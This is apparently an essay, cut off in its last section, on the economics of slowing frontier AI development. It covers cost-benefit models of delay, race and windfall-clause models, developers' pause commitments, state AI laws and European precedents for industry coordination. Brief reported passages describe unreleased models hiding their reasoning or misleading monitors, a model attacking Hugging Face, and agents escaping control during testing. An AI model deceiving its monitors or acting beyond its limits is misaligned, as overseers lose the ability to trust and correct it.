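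The $500 billion a year in the invented example is about 0.4% of world output. That is small next to Jones's figures, which suggests that cost alone is a weak argument against a short delay. But his result is about spending that reduces risk, and a delay reduces risk only if somebody uses the time well. If a larger safety budget could reduce risk by the same amount without slowing development, users would not have to wait.

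### Adopting a risky technology slowly

Jones treats the risk as known, while Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider what to do when people learn about the risk over time. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If the technology does, some of the sectors that switched cannot go back.

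Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. In one example, there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, and if it is, the danger takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come has fallen from 20% to about 8%. It therefore makes sense to adopt the technology first in the sectors where the least could go wrong, and in the others as confidence grows.

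In this example, the assumed damage is one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the best path takes about 40 years to reach every sector. If it grows 1.8 points faster, the best path takes almost 60. A better technology should spread more slowly here because its power to do harm grows along with its usefulness. When the possible damage is small, a better technology should spread faster.

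Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing risky uses, or temporarily banning the technology only in the most dangerous sectors. A temporary ban in power stations, for example, would not affect someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails.

Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions, and their example is not a timetable for AI. They assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how little they use the technology. If people learn mostly by using it, as they did with many flaws in chatbots, they would learn less if adoption were very slow. The model is also about using a technology, while pacing limits how fast developers build it.

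### The case that delay costs lives

Bostrom compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal condition. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might live another 1,400. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance *x* of it killing everyone satisfies

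(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which allows a risk of up to 97%.

That calculation also compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety improves, the best delay usually ranges from none to a few years. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly until the technology is ready, then pausing briefly before launch.

His timing model probably exaggerates the harm of a short wait. It assumes that everyone has a 1-in-40 (2.5%) chance of dying each year, to match the 40 years they have left. But about 62 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or only about 0.8%, because most people's deaths are decades away. Suppose a year's wait would cut the risk of a fatal launch from 20% to 19%. Waiting would lower a person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 80% to 79% at the model's death rate, but raise it to 80.4% at the actual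 rate.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. A commenter on the LessWrong version expected people to quote the paper as a case for acceleration, but said its calculation had "close to zero relevance for policy". That criticism is too harsh, because people would die during a delay and anyone proposing a slowdown should count those deaths. But the 97% figure is a poor guide to whether developers should wait another year.

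### Whether a delay makes AI safer

The break-even rule is useful only if Δp is positive. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models what has to happen during a delay for it to help. His scenario begins when AI can do all software engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. These figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a research group, and Gan stresses that they are not estimates.

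In Gan's model, danger comes both from using a powerful model and from building a stronger one. A pause stops the building but prolongs the danger from the existing model, so it adds risk if nobody learns anything in the meantime. Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual effort removes 8.3% of all later danger, a figure he fits to another of the AI Futures Project's judgments. Under that assumption, a year's pause at the start, with computing power moved from capability research to safety research, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If a year's delay costs $500 billion and the damage at risk is $100 trillion, the delay has to cut the risk by only half a percentage point to justify its cost. That is less than a hundredth of the cut in Gan's scenario.

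At the usual level of safety research, an extra month of delay reduces the total risk if it comes before about month 16 and increases it if it comes later. By that point the existing model is very dangerous, and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer. Bostrom, however, expects researchers to learn most once they have the finished system to study, which favours pausing late. The disagreement depends largely on how well lessons from weaker models apply to stronger ones. When Gan assumes that half the knowledge is lost along the way and that research becomes three times as productive, the best time to start a year's pause moves from the beginning to month 9.

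A delay can also let less careful developers take the lead. Suppose careful developers have an 80% chance of building a dangerous model first, with a 2% risk of disaster if they do, and less careful developers have a 20% chance, with a 5% risk. The overall risk is 2.6%. If the careful developers slow down and halve their own risk to 1%, but their chance of being first falls to 50%, the overall risk rises to 3%. So whether a slowdown helps depends on how many developers it binds and how far behind the others are.

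Bostrom lists other ways for a pause to go wrong. Chips and algorithms may keep improving while training stops, so that AI advances in a sudden leap when the pause ends. An exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to accept another when they need it. Most of these dangers are greater with a long halt than with a modest limit on pace and outside checks on how developers use the time.

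### How large the risk is

Estimates of the risk range from about 1% to 75%. Much of the spread comes from disagreement, but some arises because the estimates cover different events and periods. The table shows what share of the risk a half-year delay would have to remove to be worthwhile in two of the earlier examples. The delay would have to cut the risk by 0.25 percentage points in the example of the $100 trillion disaster, and by 0.39 points in the hopeful medical case, in which AI would prevent all deaths but might cause extinction.

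| Source of the estimate | Risk | Share to remove: $100 trillion disaster | Share to remove: hopeful medical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI researcher Yann LeCun, as Growiec and Prettner represent his view | 1% | 25% | 39% |
| Survey of AI researchers, lower median | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting group, for an AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 1% | 1.6% |
| AI Futures Project, for 18 months at full speed | 75% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

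The survey covered more than 2,500 researchers, whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Anyone who accepts even the lower figure should favour a half-year delay that removes a tenth of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should reject the delay in both examples, since even removing the risk completely would not justify it.

People between those positions can disagree about the size of the risk and still agree about a delay. Someone who puts the risk at only 5% should support a delay if they expect it to bring real progress, and even someone who puts it at 75% should oppose a delay they think would achieve nothing. Evidence of how much progress safety researchers make in six months would therefore help more than another survey of risk estimates, at least for people who already take the risk seriously.

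### Who waits and who is protected

Patients can lose the most from a delay. Suppose an illness kills half of its patients each year, and AI would produce a cure today if it were not delayed. A six-month delay gives each patient a 29% chance of dying before the cure arrives, compared with about 0.03% for a healthy 20-year-old over the same period. If the delay cuts the chance of extinction by one percentage point, the 20-year-old clearly benefits, but the patient loses far more than they gain. The patient's loss is smaller if the cure would have spent those six months waiting for a place in a clinical trial anyway.

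Bostrom extends this to the old, the sick and the poor, who have more reason to want AI soon than people who are young and comfortable. Jones's model gives a similar result for income. With a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption to the average American, 2.5 to someone who consumes half as much, and 13 to someone who consumes twice as much. If AI offers 10% growth at a 2% annual risk, the gamble is worth taking only for people who value a year of life at less than 5 years of consumption. The poorer person should therefore accept it and the other two should refuse. This assumes that the growth reaches the poorer person, which may not happen without rules for sharing it.

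Self-interest alone does not determine people's views on delay. Häggström writes in *Full Speed Ahead* that he is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should be more impatient than most people. Yet he finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in the present circumstances and worries about surviving to 65.

Subscribers go without better models and may lose some of the service they have now. In the strictest policy Gan examines, developers put all their computing into research, and subscribers get nothing for two and a half years. The risk falls from 75% to 8%. Subscribers lose only 13% of the value they would have received over five years, because most of that value comes late, when models are better and computing is plentiful. They lose about 4% under a milder version, which works only if safety research is more productive. But a company that depends on AI every day might not survive to benefit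 from the later years.

Developers might choose a slower pace than their customers would. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan estimates that three racing developers would get through the same 18 months of development with a 75% risk of disaster. If they chose one common pace to protect their own future profits, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% risk. The calculation leaves out what customers lose over the extra four years and what the public loses in a disaster.

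**People exposed to accidents or misuse** gain from a delay that improves safety, whether or not they use AI. Many will never know they benefited, because a hospital that escapes a cyberattack looks the same as one that nobody tried to attack. They are therefore unlikely to campaign for a slowdown as hard as patients might campaign against one.

**Future generations** have the most at stake in avoiding extinction and lose very little from a short delay. A child born in 2060 will hardly be affected by whether a cure arrived in 2031 or 2032. Jones finds that giving the future more weight can justify an extinction risk of over 90% if AI would also double lifespans, but that again compares AI with no AI. Future people would benefit from longer lives with or without a short delay, so they would want the present generation to take the safer route.

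### Why a larger total does not make the division fair

In the 2%-to-1.5% example at the start, the world gains $250 billion overall. If some patients also die because of the delay, the total could still be positive, but nobody can compensate those patients. Future generations benefit too, but they cannot compensate people alive today. Other beneficiaries could support the patients' families or fund other treatments, which would help but would not undo the loss.

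The total also depends on the value assigned to each life. If that value is based on what people would pay to avoid a risk, a rich person's life counts for more than a poor person's, because the rich person can pay more. The earlier examples avoid this by valuing every life at $1 million. Some philosophers would go further and give extra weight to whoever is worst off. Bostrom thinks this generally favours speed, because the old and the sick have the least time left. Someone who thinks dying at 20 is a greater misfortune than dying at 80 could use the same principle to favour caution.

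Consent also matters. A patient who chooses risky surgery accepts the danger for herself, but a developer that launches a dangerous model endangers billions of people who were never asked. A slowdown also makes patients wait without their consent. This is a good reason for governments to decide instead of developers, although voters cannot speak for people in other countries or those not yet born.

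Governments can also design a slowdown to be less unfair. They could restrict the training of more dangerous models while leaving medical researchers free to use existing ones, and have developers give those researchers some of the computing freed up by the slower pace. More places in clinical trials would bring treatments to patients sooner, even if the next model came later.

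## Whether individual firms have reason to keep to an agreement

Every developer can gain from an agreement and still gain more by breaking it. In the two-developer game described earlier, each developer did better by cutting corners, whatever the other did, but the developers were identical. Real developers are ahead of or behind each other, and their position affects whether a promise to be careful is worth keeping.

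### A race between a leader and a follower

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which position matters. The paper began as a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in a journal in 2016.

Several teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions have no direct effect on the risk.

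A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins as long as the winner's AI works, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, which are 0.8 for the leader and 0.5 for the follower, with an enmity of 0.5.

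| | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep an agreement on full safety | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only the follower breaks it | just under 0.7 | 30% | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Both race | 0.6 | 40% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Both teams prefer the agreement to the race. But if the leader keeps to full safety, its score is −0.2, and the follower can beat that score by lowering its own safety to just under 0.7. This gives the follower about a 70% chance of success, which is worth more to it than the 0.5 it gets by letting the leader win, so it breaks the agreement.

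The leader then trims its own precautions to get back in front, the follower trims again, and so on. They stop when the leader's safety has fallen to 0.6. To win at that point, the follower would have to go below 0.3, and its payoff would be no better than if it let the leader win. In general, the leader's safety ends up at

s = Δ/e,

where Δ is the gap in capability, up to a maximum of 1. If the gap were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the leader's safety would be only 0.2 and the chance of disaster 80%. If it were 0.5 or more, the leader would be completely safe without any agreement. So an agreement does most good in a close race, where the follower is also most tempted to break it.

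### More teams, more hostility and more information

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the average risk by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting precautions.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. However, each of the *n* teams already has a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins it now carries an extra risk of ε. The gain and the cost balance when

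s = μ/(en),

again up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. The next table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to give the average risk of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
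| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and two teams that know they are closely matched have a reason to race. But they admit that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

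OpenAI has recently taken the opposite approach. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, published internal measurements of how well its models predict text, which he considers a key sign of progress. He accepted that this shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. He may be right if the measurements lead to common limits, but otherwise rivals will only have learned how close the race is. An outside evaluator who reports only whether a developer is keeping its promises would avoid part of this problem.

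Armstrong and colleagues also suggest directing research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks, and merging teams or starting joint projects. A merger, however, would leave users with fewer companies to choose from.

### How a windfall clause changes the race

A developer has less reason to cut safety if the winner must share the prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added to the race model a promise that the winner will give a fixed share of its prize to good causes. This rule is simpler than the profit brackets that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed.

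Suppose the leader and follower from the first table both promise to donate half the prize, and both value a donated dollar at 80% of a dollar of their own profit. A successful winner now gets 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.9. The loser values the rival's remaining profit at half and the donations at 80%, so it gets (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.65. The promise reduces the advantage of winning over losing from 0.5 to 0.25.

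If the leader is completely safe, the follower can still win by cutting its safety to just under 0.7, but its payoff would be 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. That is less than the 0.65 it gets by letting the leader win, so it has no reason to cut. Compared with the race, the leader's payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and the follower's from 0.3 to 0.65. Both give up money but gain more than that by avoiding the disaster.

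Full safety in this example requires a promise to give away at least about 45% of the prize. Under the schedule of O'Keefe and colleagues, a company earning 10% of world output would give away 18.1%, which would cut the risk of disaster in this example from 40% to 29%.

The result also requires the winner and loser to value the donations equally. Larks objects that control of the donations could become a prize. To model this, suppose the winner chooses the causes and the loser regards them as worthless. The winner still gets 0.9 from success, but the loser gets only 0.25, so the gap between winning and losing grows to 0.65. The leader's safety falls to about 0.42 and the risk of disaster rises to 58%, compared with 40% without the clause. The clause's benefit therefore depends heavily on independent control of the money.

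### Who would sign, and when

A firm might sign before it knows whether it will lead. Bova and colleagues' main example has two firms, a μ of 2 and an enmity of 0.5. Without a clause, the risk of disaster is 23% and each firm's expected payoff is about 0.58. If both promise the entire prize, neither has any reason to race and the risk is zero, but each firm's payoff is then only the value it places on the donations. Both firms gain by signing if they value donations at more than 58% of their own profit.

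When the race is more dangerous, firms will sign a clause even if they value donations less. With five firms, each firm's expected payoff without a clause is only 0.33, so it would sign even if it valued donations at 35% of its own profit. At that valuation, it would prefer a rival's victory to the donations, but it would still sign because the clause prevents a disaster that is otherwise very likely.

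Bova and colleagues make the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm has to worry about binding itself while others stay free. But this also gives each firm a veto, which could be a serious problem with a dozen developers in several countries.

Firms can also agree after a leader emerges. In the two-team example, the leader would still sign, because it prefers giving away 45% of a safe prize to keeping all of a dangerous one. The follower gains whenever the leader does. A clause agreed this late can also be weaker, because the firms know the size of the gap and can choose the smallest promise that makes the leader act safely.

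Bova and colleagues conclude that firms that signed a donation clause early would have no incentive to leave later. Under their own payoffs, however, a leader that is far ahead would have one, because it would make its AI completely safe anyway and the clause would only cost it money. In their main example, the leader ends up that far ahead 56% of the time. If it left, the public would still get a safe AI but would lose the donations. A promise to share wealth therefore most needs a binding contract when the winner is dominant, because the benefit of avoiding a race can't be relied on to make the winner keep it.

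### Which results depend on the assumptions

Sharing the prize should weaken the motive to race in many other models too, since this only requires that losing becomes less harmful, but the exact percentages would differ. Both models have a single race with one winner, and capabilities never change. AI developers release new systems every few months, and several can make money at once, so a developer loses less by coming second. Repeated rounds also make cooperation easier, as in the two-developer game.

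The models also give every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster, so each has a strong reason to avoid one. A real developer might survive an accident that mostly hurt other people, and if so, it would take more risks than the formulas predict. Sharing the prize would do little to help if a developer cut precautions without realising it.

Neither model includes the public, so a result that suits every firm may still be too dangerous for everyone else. Bova and colleagues also assume that no firm can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. If a firm could earn the same windfall from safe AI, it would have less to gain by signing an agreement.

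### What each developer would want

In the two-team example, the leader gains more than the follower from a common safety level, 0.4 compared with 0.2. It would win anyway, but the agreement lets it win safely. It doesn't need compensation as long as it stays ahead. In the model, a leader far enough ahead gains nothing from an agreement, since nobody can pressure it into cutting safety, though it may still want one to stop a rival from catching up.

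A close follower would need compensation, because it gets 0.5 by keeping the agreement and 0.7 by breaking it while the leader complies. The leader could pay it slightly more than 0.2 and still have almost 0.8, which is more than the 0.6 it would get from racing. The leader would have to pay after the follower had kept its promise. The payment would also closely resemble paying a competitor not to compete, which antitrust law is meant to stop. A share in the winner's profits, or access to its model for the follower's own products, might give the follower the same incentive with less legal risk.

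In the model, a distant follower is a reliable partner. With a capability of 0.1, it could beat a completely safe leader only by lowering its own safety below 0.3, so it would rather let the leader win and receive 0.5. In practice it may be a poor partner, because a slowdown that applies only to the leaders is its best chance to catch up. A rule for all developers could exempt each one until its models reach a set level of capability. The exemption would add little danger if similar models already existed, but the leaders would lose some of their advantage and might want compensation themselves.

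An open-weight developer would have to give up more than speed. It cannot recall a model after people have downloaded it, so an agreement to withdraw dangerous models or monitor their use could prevent it from releasing the weights of its best models. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the closed ones, and a joint slowdown by closed developers would help the open-weight developer win their customers. To join, it would probably need another way to earn money, such as using cheap computing power to sell access to a model it keeps on its own servers.

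Compensating a Chinese open-weight developer would be harder. Advanced chips are an obvious thing to offer, but Amodei wants the United States to keep its chip export controls while it pursues coordination with China. A Chinese company would then have to slow down without getting the chips it most lacks. It might still agree if its government feared an accident as much as the American government did.

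Developers with such different interests may struggle to agree even on what to limit. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman had explained to employees three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. It predicted that pacing would be difficult for OpenAI and that agreement among all the leading developers would be even harder.

### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

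In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. OpenAI said it was concerned that a race late in development could leave no time for precautions. This commitment would solve the problem in the two-team example, because a follower that joins the leader has no reason to undercut it.

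The promise in OpenAI's charter left the company to decide whether a rival was careful enough, shared its values and was close to succeeding. The charter suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Companies usually disagree about all of these, and each has an interest in finding its rivals less responsible than itself. OpenAI has continued to compete with Anthropic. This doesn't prove that it broke the promise, since it can argue that nobody has met the conditions, but no outsider could have enforced the promise.

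By June 2026, OpenAI was giving a different account of who should decide. It argued that democratic governments should set the rules and that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This position is reasonable for a company that doubts its rivals would follow its lead, but it also means that OpenAI gives up nothing until a government acts.

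### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause even if other developers did not. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The revised policy relies more on publishing risks, inviting outside review and describing what the whole industry would need to do.

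The race model supports this argument only in some cases. In the two-team example, a leader that keeps to full safety alone loses the race, but the risk of disaster is 30%, compared with 40% when it races, because the follower can win without cutting safety as much. If the gap were 0.4 instead of 0.3, the leader's restraint would raise the risk from 20% to 40%. Restraint could also backfire with two close followers. If their capabilities were 0.5 and 0.4, they would race each other and produce an 80% risk. Anthropic's worry is plausible because it has several serious competitors, but that worry is not a general reason for companies never to pause alone.

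Anthropic kept to the same reasoning in June, when it called for a way for developers and governments to slow or pause together (Quartz, 2026). It wrote that a meaningful slowdown "would require multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier" and that these labs would have to be in multiple countries (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

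By November, Anthropic had nonetheless taken some steps alone. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei had disclosed a training delay in his second essay on pacing. Outside evaluators had also begun work inside the company. Amodei described these and other actions as first steps towards following his proposed law voluntarily, which Anthropic hopes to formalise over time. He wrote that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop building AI if it came to believe it couldn't do so safely.

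A delay is better evidence than a promise because the developer gives something up by delaying. It shows that a developer can exercise some caution without an agreement, as the model predicts when the leader is comfortably ahead, but not what the company would do if a rival were about to overtake it. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's record mixed, since it has sometimes done the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes hasn't. Until Anthropic formalises its steps, it can also reverse them, as it did with the promise to pause.

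### Models that developers keep to themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Drawing on more than two dozen sources for Axios, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or misled monitors about it.

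Some researchers told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

A developer that holds back a release gives up less than it seems to. It loses sales, and users don't get the better model, but its own researchers can still use that model to build the next one. If AI is now speeding up AI research, a company can keep up with its competitors without selling anything new. Employees at both companies have discussed permanently keeping the most advanced models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The model that attacked Hugging Face was also unreleased.

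An agreement that covered only releases would be fairly easy for a developer to keep, because the developer could comply while giving up little. An agreement on training would protect the public better but require developers to give up more. Rivals would also find compliance harder to check, because training runs, unlike releases, are not public.

### Making a breach easier to detect

Detection changes the follower's calculation. Return to the two-team example, and assume that the leader responds as soon as it learns that the follower has broken the agreement. They then race as before, and the follower gets 0.3. If nobody notices in time, it gets 0.7. With a probability *q* of timely detection, breaking the agreement is worth

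0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q.

When *q* is above one half, breaking the agreement yields less than the 0.5 from keeping it. Inspectors can miss some breaches, but they have to catch the others early enough for the leader to respond.

Amodei wants outside evaluators to examine how companies train their models as well as the finished products. Examining training makes sense if the most dangerous models never go on sale. But evaluators who work at only one company can't provide a check on its rivals. Evaluators at Anthropic let OpenAI check on Anthropic, but Anthropic can't check on OpenAI until evaluators at OpenAI have the same access.

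California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that a company's competitors would have little chance of finding out if it broke an agreement. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI officials had admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. The courts have yet to test these claims, but if they are true, even a state with subpoena powers struggled to get information from OpenAI, and a competitor has no such powers.

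### Making a breach more expensive

A penalty for dangerous conduct can influence a developer before a disaster, while it still has money to lose. In the two-team example, the follower gets 0.7 by breaking the agreement and 0.5 by keeping it, so it would keep the agreement if it expected a court to take more than 29% of the 0.7.

In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and asked a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. Boone (2026) explained in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state considers the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the public at large. The attack did little economic damage, so a claim for profits could cost OpenAI far more than a claim for compensation.

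OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major developer had identified. This argument serves OpenAI's interests, but penalizing one company does put it at a disadvantage against equally careless rivals. The penalty could also lead other developers to disclose less, since a prosecutor has less to use against a company that makes no admissions or promises. OpenAI itself announced the Hugging Face attack, and Boone's account partly concerns the allegation that the company's safety promises were deceptive.

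### The California, New York and Illinois laws

State laws reduce this advantage of silence by requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a framework, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require a framework and incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

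The audits should do the most to help developers trust each other, because an auditor can compare what a company has published with what it does. The fines are too small to matter on their own. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes, based on its latest quarterly revenue. Being caught may still be expensive if the published record supports a larger lawsuit or drives away customers.

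A developer that obeys these laws doesn't fall behind rivals that must obey them too. But the laws don't specify who should slow down or by how much, and a company could comply fully while building stronger models as fast as it can.

The laws also suit leaders and close followers better than other developers. According to Lawfare, the California and New York rules depend on a developer having at least $500 million in annual revenue, which is meant to spare smaller companies, though startups dispute that it does. A distant follower below the threshold can use a slowdown to catch up without the same obligations, and so can an open-weight developer that earns little from a very capable model. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover both, but a small company might then need public money for audits.

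## Who gained when other industries coordinated on safety or quality

Rivals in other industries have agreed to stop making wasteful washing machines, to close coal plants and to inspect each other's reactors. Regulators and economists have measured how several of these agreements affected companies, buyers and everyone else. The most detailed figures come from Europe, where companies that restrict competition have to prove that their customers benefit.

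### The European fair-share rule

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts an agreement that meets four conditions, which the law firm Slaughter and May summarises:

1. The agreement brings benefits that are objective, concrete and verifiable.
2. The restriction is indispensable for achieving them.
3. Consumers receive a fair share of them.
4. The companies still compete in at least one respect.

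"Consumers" here means the people and businesses that buy the product. As a group, they must end up no worse off. An agreement that adds €10 to the price of an appliance passes if the appliance also saves its buyer €12 in electricity, but fails if it saves only €8, however much the companies gain. This is stricter than the Kaldor–Hicks test, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers. But it gives companies more room than American law did in the engineers' case, where the courts refused to weigh safety at all.

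### Washing machines: buyers and the public both gained

In 1997 Europe's washing-machine makers agreed, through their trade association CECED, to phase out their least efficient models. EU labels graded machines from A (best) to G. With a few exceptions, the companies stopped making or importing classes E to G after 1997 and class D after 1999. Each company reported its sales to an independent consultant, who gave competitors only the totals.

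The agreement clearly restricted competition. The companies that joined had about 95% of the market, and 1,718 of the 2,730 models on sale in 1995 would disappear, though these made up only 10–11% of the machines sold in 1997. The agreement also helped companies that already specialised in efficient machines more than others, because they no longer had to fear that a rival would undercut them with a cheap, wasteful one.

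The Commission approved the agreement in January 2000, although the title of the official text, the European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000), gives the year as 1999. The Commission estimated that improving a machine to class C cost between €6.30 and €60, and that the buyer would recover this through lower electricity bills in 9 to 40 months. A buyer who paid €60 more and took 40 months to recover it would save €1.50 a month. Over the average machine's life of 12 years, that buyer would save €216 and end up €156 ahead.

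The effects on individual buyers varied around the average. The companies estimated that reaching a slightly higher average efficiency than they had promised would raise prices by 1–2% in northern Europe, but by 8–14% in southern Europe and the UK, where people bought more of the inefficient machines. People who rarely did laundry would also take longer to recover the extra money they spent.

The public gained because power stations polluted less. The Commission valued each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided at €41–61, and put higher values on other pollutants. At those prices, the reductions the industry expected by 2010 were worth roughly €230 million to €360 million a year. The Commission concluded that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the machines, enough to justify the agreement even if buyers had saved nothing. Most of the people who benefited were also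 buyers, since 77% to 96% of households owned a washing machine, depending on the country.

The companies also had to show that nothing milder would work. If they had promised only to raise the industry's average efficiency, large retailers might have kept ordering the cheapest machines. Better information would not have been enough either, because buyers ignore the pollution they cause for others. Martinez López (2000), in *Commission approves an agreement to improve energy efficiency of washing machines*, added that the agreement made legislation on minimum efficiency unnecessary.

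By 2001 the average European washing machine used 0.208 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of laundry, 30.6% less than before and below the target of 0.24, according to CECED's (2004) summary of its commitments. Some of this improvement would have happened anyway, as energy use had already fallen by 40% between 1978 and 1994 without an agreement. The Commission had expected the agreement to bring a 20% improvement in four years instead of eight.

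### Dutch coal plants: buyers would have paid too much

In 2013 Dutch energy companies planned to close five coal plants from the 1980s that made up about 10% of the country's generating capacity. The plan was part of a national energy agreement that also involved unions, environmental groups and the government. The companies' trade association asked the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) whether the plan was legal.

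The closures would have raised wholesale electricity prices by about 0.9% from 2016 to 2021, according to ACM's *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt*. Dutch customers would have paid €75 million a year more, and part of that would have gone to the same companies' remaining plants. In return, the country would have had cleaner air:

| Pollutant | Reduction a year | Value per kilogram | Benefit a year |
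|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 1.5 million kg | €9.40 | €14 million |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2.0 million kg | €5.40 | €11 million |
| Fine particles | 0.1 million kg | €44.30 | €4 million |

ACM rounded the total to €30 million, which left customers €45 million a year worse off. It advised that the plan probably broke competition law.

The result depended on leaving out carbon dioxide. The plants would have emitted 4.7 million tonnes less each year, and valuing each tonne at only €10 would have closed the gap. But European power companies need a permit for every tonne they emit, and the total number of permits is fixed. Someone else could buy the permits the Dutch plants no longer needed and emit the same amount, so ACM counted almost no benefit from the reduction. The Commission had been able to count carbon dioxide for washing machines because the permit system did not start until 2005.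 Without carbon dioxide, the washing machine agreement would have lost about 60% of the pollution benefits in the estimate above.

The companies replied that they would invest in offshore wind only if they could close the coal plants, and their consultants added that higher electricity prices would save the government €18 million a year in subsidies. ACM thought the link to the agreement was too indirect, and those savings would not have filled the gap. Critics also complained that ACM had judged only one part of a larger national bargain. In ACM's *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market*, a board member answered that ACM had decided only whether companies could arrange the closures among themselves. It had not carried out a full social cost-benefit analysis and had no opinion on whether closing the plants was desirable. The government later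 closed the plants by setting legal efficiency requirements.

### Chicken welfare: counting what shoppers would pay

Dutch poultry producers and supermarkets agreed on a higher minimum standard for chicken, called the "Chicken of Tomorrow". The birds would live for 45 days instead of 40, with 19 per square metre instead of 21. Supermarkets, which sold 95% of the country's chicken, would stop selling anything below the standard.

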